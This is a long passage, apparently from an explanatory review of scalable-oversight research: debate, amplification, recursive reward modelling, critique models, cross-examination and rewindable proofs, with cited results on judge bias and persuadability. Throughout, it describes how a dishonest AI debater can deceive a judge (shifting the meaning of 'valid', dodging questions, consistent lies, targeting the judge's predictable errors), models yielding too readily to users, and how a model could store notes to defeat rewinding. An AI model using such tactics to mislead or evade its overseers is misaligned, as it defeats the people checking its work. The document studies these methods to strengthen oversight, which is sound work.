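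Debate can work even when the judge would never think of the right sub-question, because the debaters choose what to dispute. If the question is which of a thousand holiday destinations is best, one debater names a destination and the other has to name a better one, so a judge who can compare two places needs only two statements. Amplification has to narrow down the list in stages, about ten if each stage halves the list. A drawback of debate is that a debater who answers a sub-question has a position to defend, while a copy of the model in amplification has no stake in the final answer.

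Irving has since described both methods as ways to speed up a large computation that would otherwise have to follow every branch. If the judge has a consistent bias, the full computation may give a bad answer, and speeding it up would not correct it.

### Recursive reward modelling trains the judge's assistants

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start from ordinary reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A reward model predicts how the judge would rate an output, and another model is trained to raise that predicted rating. This requires a judge who can tell good outputs from bad ones. For harder tasks, Leike and colleagues propose first using the same method to train assistants on narrower tasks. The assistants then help the judge rate a new model's outputs on the harder task, and these ratings train the reward model that scores the new model. Once trained,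 the new model can help the judge with an even harder task.

For example, to train a model to write fantasy novels, a judge would have to read every novel it wrote. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so the judge can train an assistant for each by rating its work. Unlike a critic in a debate, an assistant earns its reward for helping the judge, not for getting the novel rejected.

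The assistants have to cover every aspect that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot makes sense, the new model can write an incoherent plot without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could list the aspects to check while another looks for omissions.

The method also relies on answers being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" may be as hard as answering the question. They argue that requiring the model to explain its answer solves this, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. They leave open whether an assistant's mistakes cause larger ones in the next model, or whether training can reduce them, for example by using several assistants that look for each other's errors.

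### Summarising whole novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) combined elements of amplification and recursive reward modelling in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. For each kind of step, people compared two summaries of the same text. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these preferences and used its scores to train the summariser.

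People judged each summary only against the text immediately below it in the tree, which often consisted of other summaries. The reward for one summary didn't depend on any other part of the tree. Comparisons that required people to read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than human ones. Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than summaries from any individual step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. Training on the whole tree did not improve on training on its first part, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

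Some mistakes could not be detected by checking a single step. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to know this and reported a marriage proposal. A person who compared the summary with the passage alone might well have approved it. Wu and colleagues also point out that small signs of love or resentment can be too minor for any chapter's summary, although together they form a main theme of the book. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that researchers still don't know which tasks can usefully be broken down.

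### Helping a judge to find flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in answers. People who saw the critiques found more flaws at every level of severity than people who didn't, although most of the extra flaws were minor. They took only slightly longer. When people used one of the model's critiques, they left it unedited about 85% of the time.

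A critic's output also has to be scored. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of the altered code. They knew where at least one real bug was, but it wasn't always obvious which critique should rank higher. One critique might correctly describe a serious bug but also invent another, while a second might make only two true but trivial complaints. The contractors therefore gave separate ratings for how comprehensive each critique was and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

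Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that this critic did better than individual people, but that people who used it did no better than the critic alone. They looked for a way people could still add something, using the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI system that split each sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

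However, on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the system's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the system's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the system too much. As they gained practice, even the search results and quotations alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. In recursive reward modelling, ratings of this kind train the next reward model, so that model would also learn from the judge's misplaced trust.

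*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed previous work and found that simple oversight methods had probably worked partly because the human judges knew things that the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so some earlier successes may not last.

Critiques can also go straight to the model that wrote the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticised a stronger model's answer, the stronger model revised it, and further training taught the stronger model to answer as well without the critique. This resembles amplification, with critiques in place of sub-answers. The stronger model's results on reasoning and alignment tests improved over successive rounds of training, but the gains depended on critiques that did not mislead it.

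### Criticising the critics

If a critique is too hard to judge, another critic can criticise it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes judging easier. A first-level critic saw two answers to a multiple-choice question, with their reasoning, and then gave its own answer. A second-level critic saw two of these critiques and the original answers, and a third-level critic saw all of this plus two second-level critiques.

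When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose at every level. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, first answers were right 66.3% of the time, and the three levels of critique that followed reached 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8%. Because each level draws on more people's work, Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that used about the same effort. A vote among seven first answers was right 85.9% of the time, and a vote among second-level critiques 91.2%. Measured against these votes, the third level's lead over first answers shrinks from about 27 percentage points to about eight, while its lead over second-level critiques only falls from about three points to 2.6.

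People then judged two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on harder exams, where the models mostly did better than the people. The table gives the people's accuracy.

| Exam and model | Answering unaided | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-level critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
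| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The large jump in the second column may come mainly from seeing the answers of a model that was better at the exam. The last step lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, though by less than five percentage points.

Models gained little from judging models like themselves. On questions that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 often got wrong, its critiques reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers was right, and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Second- and third-level critiques did no better when the original answers disagreed. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but stronger models that share a mistake could have the same problem. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that layers of model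 judges have limited value, because the models share biases and mostly check judgements for consistency rather than truth. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), warns that a shared preference for fluent over accurate text can grow from one layer to the next.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. They measured how well overseers of different strengths did in four games and calculated how often the chain would succeed. They expressed differences in strength in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one in a direct contest. With a 400-point gap, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games, one of which was finding backdoors in code. The rate was lower with larger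 gaps.

### One tree with 64 leaves

Suppose a claim rests on four sub-claims, each on four more, and each of those on another four. This tree has 64 leaves, and all of them must be true. Suppose also that the verdict on any leaf is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, and that nobody makes a mistake combining the verdicts.

If the top claim is true and somebody judges every leaf, the chance of at least one mistake, which is enough to reject the claim, is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. The chance is 2% for a single leaf, 8% for a claim that rests on four leaves and 28% for one that rests on 16. A false claim has little chance of passing. If exactly one leaf is false, the claim passes only if the judge gets that leaf wrong and the other 63 right, which happens about 0.6% of the time. Judging every leaf therefore gives good soundness but very poor completeness.

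In amplification, the top answer depends on all 64 leaves, even though the judge consults only four copies at a time. The 73% figure applies if mistakes pass upwards unchanged, but a model that learns from many examples can average out random mistakes, though not consistent ones. In recursive reward modelling, the result depends on how many mistakes the assistants catch. To keep the error rate at 2% at every level, they would have to correct about three quarters of the wrong results before passing them on.

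In debate, the judge examines only the leaf that the critic attacks. If one leaf is false and the critic finds it, the judge reaches the wrong verdict 2% of the time. The error rate is the same if every leaf is true and the critic can't predict the judge's mistakes. But if the critic knows which leaves the judge will get wrong, it can attack one of those. When all the leaves are true, 73% of trees contain at least one such leaf, so debate would then reject true claims as often as judging every leaf does.

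| | Debate | Amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the score | Both debaters | The model that learns to answer directly | The model that produced the output |
| What sets the score | The judge's choice of winner | Agreement with the assisted judge's answer | A prediction of the judge's assisted rating |
| Leaves that affect it | One | All 64 | Those that the assistants check |
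| Chance of rejecting a true claim | 2%, or 73% if the critic can predict the judge's mistakes | 73% if mistakes pass upwards unchanged | 73% if the assistants check every leaf and correct nothing |

Reducing random mistakes takes fairly little effort. If three independent judges vote on each leaf, the error per leaf falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the chance of any mistake among the 64 falls to about 7%. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), language models voted on each move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks and completed more than a million moves without an error. This worked because their mistakes were sufficiently independent; voting can't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

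The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested a different protocol for consistent mistakes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic may choose up to that fraction of questions and rewrite the judge's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers the critic rewrites.

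The 64-leaf argument would fail this test even if it were true. One leaf is about 1.6% of the tree, so a critic who may rewrite 2% of the leaves can defeat the claim by changing one verdict. An honest proposer would need a second, independent argument for whichever leaf the critic chose. The fraction also depends on which questions are counted, because a judge who is wrong on only 2% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the strange ones that trained debaters might steer towards.

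## Can a debater win while contradicting itself?

A debate follows only one branch of an argument, so a debater can give a word one meaning on one branch and a different meaning on another without the judge ever seeing both. Suppose the proposer defends the code change like this:

1. The new function returns the right value for every valid input.
2. Every part of the program that calls the function passes it valid input.
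3. So the function always returns the right value when the program runs.

Suppose also that the function fails on negative numbers, and that the refund code passes it −20. If the critic attacks step 1, the proposer replies that "valid" means zero or above, and that the function handles all such numbers. If the critic attacks step 2, the proposer replies that "valid" means any properly formatted number, which includes −20.

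| Meaning of "valid" | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or above | True | False |
| Any properly formatted number | False | True |

The conclusion follows only if both steps are true under the same meaning, and they never are. But the judge hears only about the step that the critic attacked, and the proposer gives that step a meaning that makes it true.

Here the critic could ask what "valid" means before choosing a step. In a longer argument, ten words with two meanings each would allow 1,024 combinations of meanings, and the critic may not be able to establish which meaning of each word is intended in the text the judge has time to read. The judge can't solve this by penalising ambiguity, because an honest debater doesn't have room to define everything either.

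### What happened when people debated

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates between people to find rules under which the honest debater would reliably win. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the work in *Writeup* (2020). The questions came from a book of short but confusing physics problems. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

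At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers hired online judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, the results were unreliable.

One reason was that dishonest debaters could dodge questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and then posed a new question. Dishonest debaters could also break the problem down in a misleading way, even when each step was true.

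The team responded by making the debates symmetrical and dividing them into narrower and narrower rounds. Both debaters now argued at the same time, in 250 characters, and then raised objections to each other's arguments. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one. The judge decided the debate mainly on the last round.

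The narrower rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a short claim without its context can mean several things. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble inside an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement may not, so the tub may not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the tub would overflow if its displacement increased, but it doesn't increase. Honest debaters struggled to explain this within the character limit, and judges did not reliably follow the explanation.

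### Questioning a copy

The team's next change was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. In one of their examples, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The argument counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", so it counts 5 twice. Cross-examination then works as follows:

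1. The honest debater picks the statement about the range and asks, in up to 200 characters, exactly which numbers it covers.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that statement. The copy knows the debate up to that point, but not which part the honest debater will attack.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters. The honest debater can ask about ten times and choose which answer to use. The judge doesn't have to follow any of this.
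4. The honest debater chooses a target. If the copy says that the range starts above 5, the target is the claim that it contains two primes. If the copy includes 5, the target is the step that adds the two counts together.
5. If the opponent later changes the definition, the honest debater shows the judge the earlier question and answer in place of an argument. The judge can then compare the two definitions.

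The copy can't tell which definition will be convenient later, so the opponent has to settle on one or risk contradicting itself. If the copy chose between two definitions at random, it would give the same answer ten times in a row only about 0.2% of the time. Refusing to answer doesn't help much, because the honest debater can show the judge the refusal if the opponent later relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but did not measure how often it led judges to the right answer.

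The copies are easy to make with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer can run the same model several times, or remove the debate's earlier messages from the text the model sees. *LM vs LM* (2023) tried a simpler kind of cross-examination, in which one model questioned another to detect factual errors. The examiners, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, asked six or seven questions on average and failed to reach a decision on 9% to 15% of claims.

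People can't copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer sends the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent commits to an answer, and the debaters replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

The second substitute, which the researchers had not tested, uses teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside the room. If a debater suspects the opponent of changing a definition, the opponent and the opponent's partner answer the same question, but the partner first reads the debate only up to the disputed statement. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the partner who had been outside. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate.

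Readers of the post pointed out that the two answers might be identical or differ only in style, and that a blind guess is right half the time. A team should therefore challenge as soon as its chances of winning fell below 50%. One suggestion was to ask a yes-or-no question instead and let the challenger win if the two partners disagreed. But an obscure question might make honest partners disagree, and dishonest partners could agree to always say yes. Others replied that randomly reversing the question would defeat that trick, unless the partners could spot the reversal. They also saw an advantage in having a person compare full answers, because a person can tell whether the difference between "dog" and "canine" matters.

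Using real copies removes the guesswork, but a debater can still word an answer carelessly. If an honest debater answers badly 5% of the time, an opponent who can ask ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer to show the judge. The judge must still decide whether that answer is a real contradiction or a slip.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never settle on a stable strategy, because they think the game has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater does best if its answers surprise the opponent but match those of its own copies. When the opponent is another copy of the same model, this is like rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot agree on it in secret.

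### Why commitment lets debate solve harder problems

If four regions on a map all border one another, three colours are not enough to make every region differ from its neighbours. A debater who claims that they are enough can still survive any single challenge by naming two different colours for the regions on either side of whichever border the critic picks, and can name new ones for the next border. The critic can expose the false claim if separate copies of the debater each name the colour of one region without knowing which border the critic will pick. If the copies all use the same colouring, two neighbouring regions must have the same colour, and the critic can show the judge those two answers. If they don't, the critic can show the judge two different colours for the same region.

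The same test works on a map with too many regions to list, as long as a short rule determines which regions share a border. Colouring such maps is one of the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself can be exponentially long. NEXP contains every problem in PSPACE, the class that debate can solve without cross-examination, and computer scientists believe it contains many more.

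Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE because a computer can work out who would win by exploring one possible exchange at a time. It can erase most of each exchange before starting the next, so it needs only about as much memory as one transcript. Cross-examination requires the answers in one exchange to agree with those in all the others, so the computer can no longer treat them separately. Barnes and colleagues also assume that the honest debater can predict how the opponent's copies will answer. They justify this by pointing out that both debaters are copies of the same model, though a debater that had worked only on its own case might not know its opponent's.

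Statements about complexity classes describe perfect play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* counts a training method as reaching a class if, for every problem in the class, a person can follow a strategy under which any model with the best possible score answers correctly. The person doesn't have to be able to check the answer. One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that plays perfectly on problems this hard, so the proofs don't establish that any real model is safe. Another replied that knowing what would happen with perfect play is still useful, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if they can prove that it would find the best strategy with unlimited data and computing power.

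Commitment also helps with computations that real models could carry out. In the 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debaters without cross-examination repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation, as in the earlier count of primes up to 16, but the proposer has to describe the computer's entire memory at each midpoint. For a million steps, the judge has to check about 20 descriptions, each possibly very long. With cross-examination, the proposer can write out every step instead, and the judge reads only the disputed one. The judge can safely skip the rest because the proposer has to fix the whole text before learning where the critic will look.

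Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use copies of the debaters to generate random numbers for computations that involve chance. Otherwise, the proposer could choose whichever outcomes suited it. A copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point, which is random if at least one copy chose at random.

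### Rewinding a single model

Debate relies on an honest critic to find the error. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses commitment instead. In its rewindable interactive proofs, a single untrusted model produces a claim and a much weaker verifier checks it. The verifier saves the model's state, sends a question, restores the saved state and sends a different question. Restoring the state erases the first question from the model's memory, so the second answer can't depend on it.

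The computation may include questions to the human-judgement oracle, which represents the judge in the theory. The prover runs the computation and records every step, including the oracle's answers. It encodes the record so that the verifier can check all of it by reading a few symbols, but it doesn't send the record. For each symbol, the verifier resets the prover to the moment when it fixed the record and asks for only that symbol. A lying prover therefore does no better than one that had to write down its whole record in advance.

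A consistent record can still contain invented oracle answers, so the verifier asks the real oracle a random sample of the questions. These checks work only if the computation is robust, meaning that its result would stay the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers changed. A false result then requires many false answers. If more than 30% of the answers had to be false, for example, the chance that 76 random checks would miss every false one is less than one in 500 billion.

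Guan and colleagues prove that an honest prover always passes, and that a lying one passes at most a third of the time, however much computing power it has. Repeating the test can make that chance arbitrarily small. How many questions the verifier asks the oracle depends on how robust the computation is, not on its length. Once the verifier has processed a description of the computation, its own work depends mainly on the length of the input and output.

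They tested how much work was required on the MNIST digits from Irving and colleagues' debate experiment, with a similar six-pixel judge as the oracle. The judge often failed to recognise a digit from a single six-pixel view, so the computation used a majority vote over its answers for many random views of the same image. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

| Oracle questions in the computation | Oracle questions from the verifier (median) | Verifier's time compared with running the computation |
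|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 6,976 times |
| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 46 times |
| 2²² | 76 | 1.17 times |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 0.12 times |

The verifier asked the oracle a median of 74 to 80 questions at every computation size, although the chance of accepting a false result was always below one in a trillion. It saved time only on computations with more than about seven million questions, because looking up the network's stored answers took very little time. With a slow oracle, such as a person, it would save time on much smaller computations. On the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation.

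The experiment measured how much work it took to check honest provers, so the protection against lying ones comes from the proof. Guan and colleagues also chose 50 images on which the vote was robust. They acknowledge that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result from about as many random views without any prover. The method becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, a case they didn't test.

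Other proof systems use cryptography to stop the prover from changing its record. The prover publishes a kind of fingerprint of the record before the verifier asks about it. When Guan and colleagues replaced this step with rewinding in an existing system for checking ordinary computations, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster.

Rewinding protects the verifier only if the model has no memory outside the saved state. A model that could write to a file or message another program might store a note about an earlier question, which restoring the model would not erase. The saved state must also include the source of any random choices. Guan and colleagues assume that saving and restoring takes no resources, but restoring a real model means copying its state each time.

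Rewinding resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms, which theorists study as multi-prover interactive proofs. Guan and colleagues show that one rewindable model can replace several separate provers without weakening the test. UK AISI lists as a related open problem whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help bring cross-examination into prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol without counterarguments.

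### Lies that stay consistent

Copies of a model questioned separately can give the same false answer without coordinating beforehand, because they start with the same knowledge and the same mistakes. If one copy wrongly answers that production runs the documented version of the library, the others will probably repeat the error. Cross-examination therefore catches a debater whose case needs two incompatible answers, but not one whose case is false and consistent. It also doesn't prevent a judge from giving verdicts that contradict each other.

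A consistent lie does give the critic a fixed claim to disprove. Suppose the proposer says from the start that "valid" means zero or above, and that no part of the program ever passes a negative number. Every copy can give the same answers, so further questions will not expose a contradiction. The critic has to find the refund code and show the judge that it passes −20.

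## Can a judge be led to accept both a claim and its negation?

A judge's verdicts can contradict each other even when each debater is consistent. Suppose the proposer argues in 20 steps that the code change is correct, and the critic argues in 20 different steps that it isn't. In each chain, the conclusion follows if all the steps are true, so at least one of the 40 steps must be false. The judge assesses each step separately and gives it a 95% chance of being true. If the judge accepts any chain whose steps are all rated above 90%, the judge will accept both and conclude that the code change is both correct and incorrect.

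Multiplying the probabilities avoids this. If the steps within a chain are independent, all 20 are true with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The two chains together account for 72%, leaving a 28% chance that both contain a false step. The judge should therefore put the probability that the code is correct somewhere between 36% and 64%. This range is coherent but doesn't help much in deciding whether to merge the change.

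A stricter threshold would help, but any fixed threshold can fail if the arguments are long enough. Since at least one of the 40 steps is false, a coherent judge's probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100%, or an average of at least 2.5% per step. The judge therefore can't rate all 40 steps more than 97.5% likely to be true, and would never accept both chains with that threshold. But two chains of 200 steps each would need a threshold of 99.75%.

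Real judges may not be coherent, and then multiplication can produce a contradiction too:

| Rating of every step | Verdict with a 90% threshold | Product for each chain | Sum of the two products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Accept both | 36% | 72% |
| 97% | Accept both | 54% | 109% |
| 98% | Accept both | 67% | 134% |

If every step is rated 97%, the ratings could all be right, but only if the steps are not independent. At 98%, the ratings can't all be right, however the steps are related, and changing how they are combined won't fix the ratings themselves.

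### When multiplication fails

If the steps aren't independent, a judge can infer little about a whole chain from the ratings of its single steps. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list the limits that probability theory sets on the chance that two claims are both true. Extended to 20 steps that are each 95% likely to be true, those limits allow the whole chain any probability from 0% to 95%. If all 20 steps rely on the same page of documentation, so that they are right or wrong together, the chain's probability is 95%, and multiplying the ratings would make a good argument look weak.

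It can also make an argument that cannot work look possible. In the earlier argument about "valid" input, the two steps needed different meanings of "valid" to be true. A judge who thinks the two meanings equally likely would give each step a 50% chance of being true and the pair 25%, even though the steps can never both be true.

The judge can avoid assuming independence by rating how likely each step is if all the earlier ones are true. The product of these ratings is then exactly the probability of the whole chain. But this requires the judge to keep the earlier steps in mind, and debate is meant to spare the judge from reading them.

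A similar problem arises when several pieces of evidence support one claim. If three reviewers each miss a security hole 10% of the time, all three miss it 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, debate and recursive reward modelling have no good way to combine correlated evidence. AI reviewers may also make more correlated mistakes than human ones, because they share training data and sometimes weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

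### Whoever speaks last

Debate saves the judge from rating every step by treating unopposed statements as true. In the earlier count of primes, for example, the judge accepted every subtotal that Bob didn't challenge. Stated in full, the rule is that a statement counts as true unless somebody refutes it, and a refutation counts unless somebody refutes that in turn. Here is how it might work for sub-claim A3:

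1. The proposer says that production runs the documented version of the library.
2. The critic produces a log that shows an older version.
3. The proposer replies that the log predates last night's update.
4. The critic replies that an engineer reversed the update this morning.

The judge accepts A3 if the debate ends after the third statement and rejects it if the debate ends after the fourth. If each side can always find another convincing reply, the verdict depends only on who speaks last. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, rejected the rule for this reason. His objection is fair if convincing replies never run out, but they do run out in the prime-counting debate. Alice eventually has to name a number that the judge can check, and Bob can win without speaking last.

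Giving up the rule causes a different problem. Demski illustrated it with a judge who can add only two numbers and has to settle a dispute about the sum of a long list. If unopposed subtotals count for nothing, a debater who splits the list in half and states a subtotal for each half gains nothing and gives the opponent two more statements to attack, so it is safer to state only the total and refuse to explain it.

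Christiano answered that an unopposed statement should count for more when more of the debate remains. If the opponent lets a statement pass with ten turns left, the judge can assume that the debater could have defended it for about that long. The opponent's silence is not evidence when no turns remain, so the judge has to rely on their own best guess. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption fails early in training, when debaters miss obvious challenges. Demski also suggested ending debates at random, so that nobody can save a weak claim for the final turn.

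### Paying debaters to concede

Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring rule meant to stop debaters from continuing to argue when they have nothing honest left to say. (Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. Demski wanted to avoid assuming it.) The judge scores each statement as soon as a debater makes it, as if nobody would answer it. A debater who makes a convincing rebuttal gains one point, and the opponent loses two. Debaters lose no points for conceding.

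In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with $100. One debater suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. The first debater replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second debater then concedes. Each has gained one point and lost two, so the second debater would have done better to concede at the start.

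The penalty is larger than the reward to discourage bluffing. Let *r* be the chance that the opponent convincingly answers a dishonest rebuttal before the debate ends. With a penalty of one point, the debater gains 1 − *r* points on average by bluffing, which is positive unless the opponent is certain to answer convincingly. With a penalty of two, the average is 1 − 2*r*, so the debater loses points by bluffing whenever *r* is above one half.

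Debate relies on the assumption that every bad argument has a good rebuttal. A good argument has no good rebuttal, but a bad rebuttal may convince the judge for a while. The assumption covers bad rebuttals too, so an honest debater can always expose them.

The difficult case is when a convincing dishonest reply always exists. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that the debaters then can't tell honesty from dishonesty by how the game goes, since every statement has a convincing answer. No scoring rule can then make honesty the only stable way to play. Demski's rule could make matters worse, because the first debater could open with a lie and the second might concede. An honest objection would probably draw a convincing reply, and the second debater would lose two points. If only winning counted, the second debater would lose nothing by objecting. Demski's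 post also discusses an objection by Vojtech Kovarik, who had argued that any departure from zero-sum scoring gives debaters a reason to overlook each other's flaws.

Shah argued that ordinary zero-sum scoring works if dishonest replies run out before the debate ends, because the honest debater then gets the last word. Demski later added a note conceding that the post gave little reason to prefer the non-zero-sum rule. Demski still preferred a weaker assumption than Shah's, that convincing dishonest replies may always exist but are harder to find in training than honest ones. Under Demski's scoring, honest objections would lose points on average unless debaters found and used these dishonest replies less than half the time.

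### How easily do verdicts change?

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Twenty model configurations (some were the same model with more or less reasoning) decided each case from the facts alone, then again after reading one argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side they had ruled against. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93% for Qwen3-32B.

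Reminding a model of its earlier verdict sometimes made it more likely to change that verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when it saw only the new argument, but 55% when the prompt also contained its first verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to training that makes models agree with users too readily.

Since these cases have no agreed answer, a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested wrong answers instead, using 14 models that handle images and text. Judges accepted answers they had called "definitely incorrect" 36% to 39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty. Explanations written to persuade worked no better on average than ordinary ones, so a model may mislead a judge without training in persuasion.

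Both experiments gave the judge only one side. Hearing both should help, but their order can affect the verdict. When Suttle and Lillis presented both parties' arguments and swapped their order, between 11% and 58% of verdicts reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time when it decided cases repeatedly without arguments, yet it reversed 18% of its verdicts after a swap. Only eight of the 20 configurations consistently favoured the first or the last speaker, so that preference explains only some of the reversals.

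GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning reversed 58% of its verdicts, no better than tossing a coin, which would reverse about half. In the main experiment with two advocates, it had seemed the hardest to persuade, because the quality of the advocates affected its verdicts least. But a single one-sided argument changed 82% of its verdicts. It apparently couldn't identify the stronger of two arguments, which can look like resistance to persuasion in a debate.

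Some models do strongly prefer one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three models compared pairs of summaries in both orders. The order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice on 908 pairs, and on 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second both times. The order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choice on only 142 pairs, and its preference for the second position was much weaker.

Some published figures are too high because of how researchers read the verdict. To save computation, they often take whichever verdict the model rates most likely as its first word, without letting it write an answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge would not have started its answer with a verdict. The shortcut showed reversals on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished its answer.

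People are sensitive to order too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the right side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 cases where the experimenters hadn't planted a cognitive bias in the debate, the figures were 75% and 32%, so people sided with the first speaker about 70% of the time. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency in *Debatrix* (2024). In debates between four teams, it always chose one of the last two to speak, usually the final one. *Debatrix* suggests that the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody gets to rebut them.

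A developer can have the judge compare every pair in both orders and treat a reversal as no verdict, but this doubles the judge's work. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), a simple classifier used the judge model's internal activity just before the verdict to predict whether swapping the order would reverse it. For all four judges, the classifier did better than predictors without access to that activity. A developer could therefore save work by repeating only the judgements that seem likely to reverse.

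### Finding contradictions without an answer key

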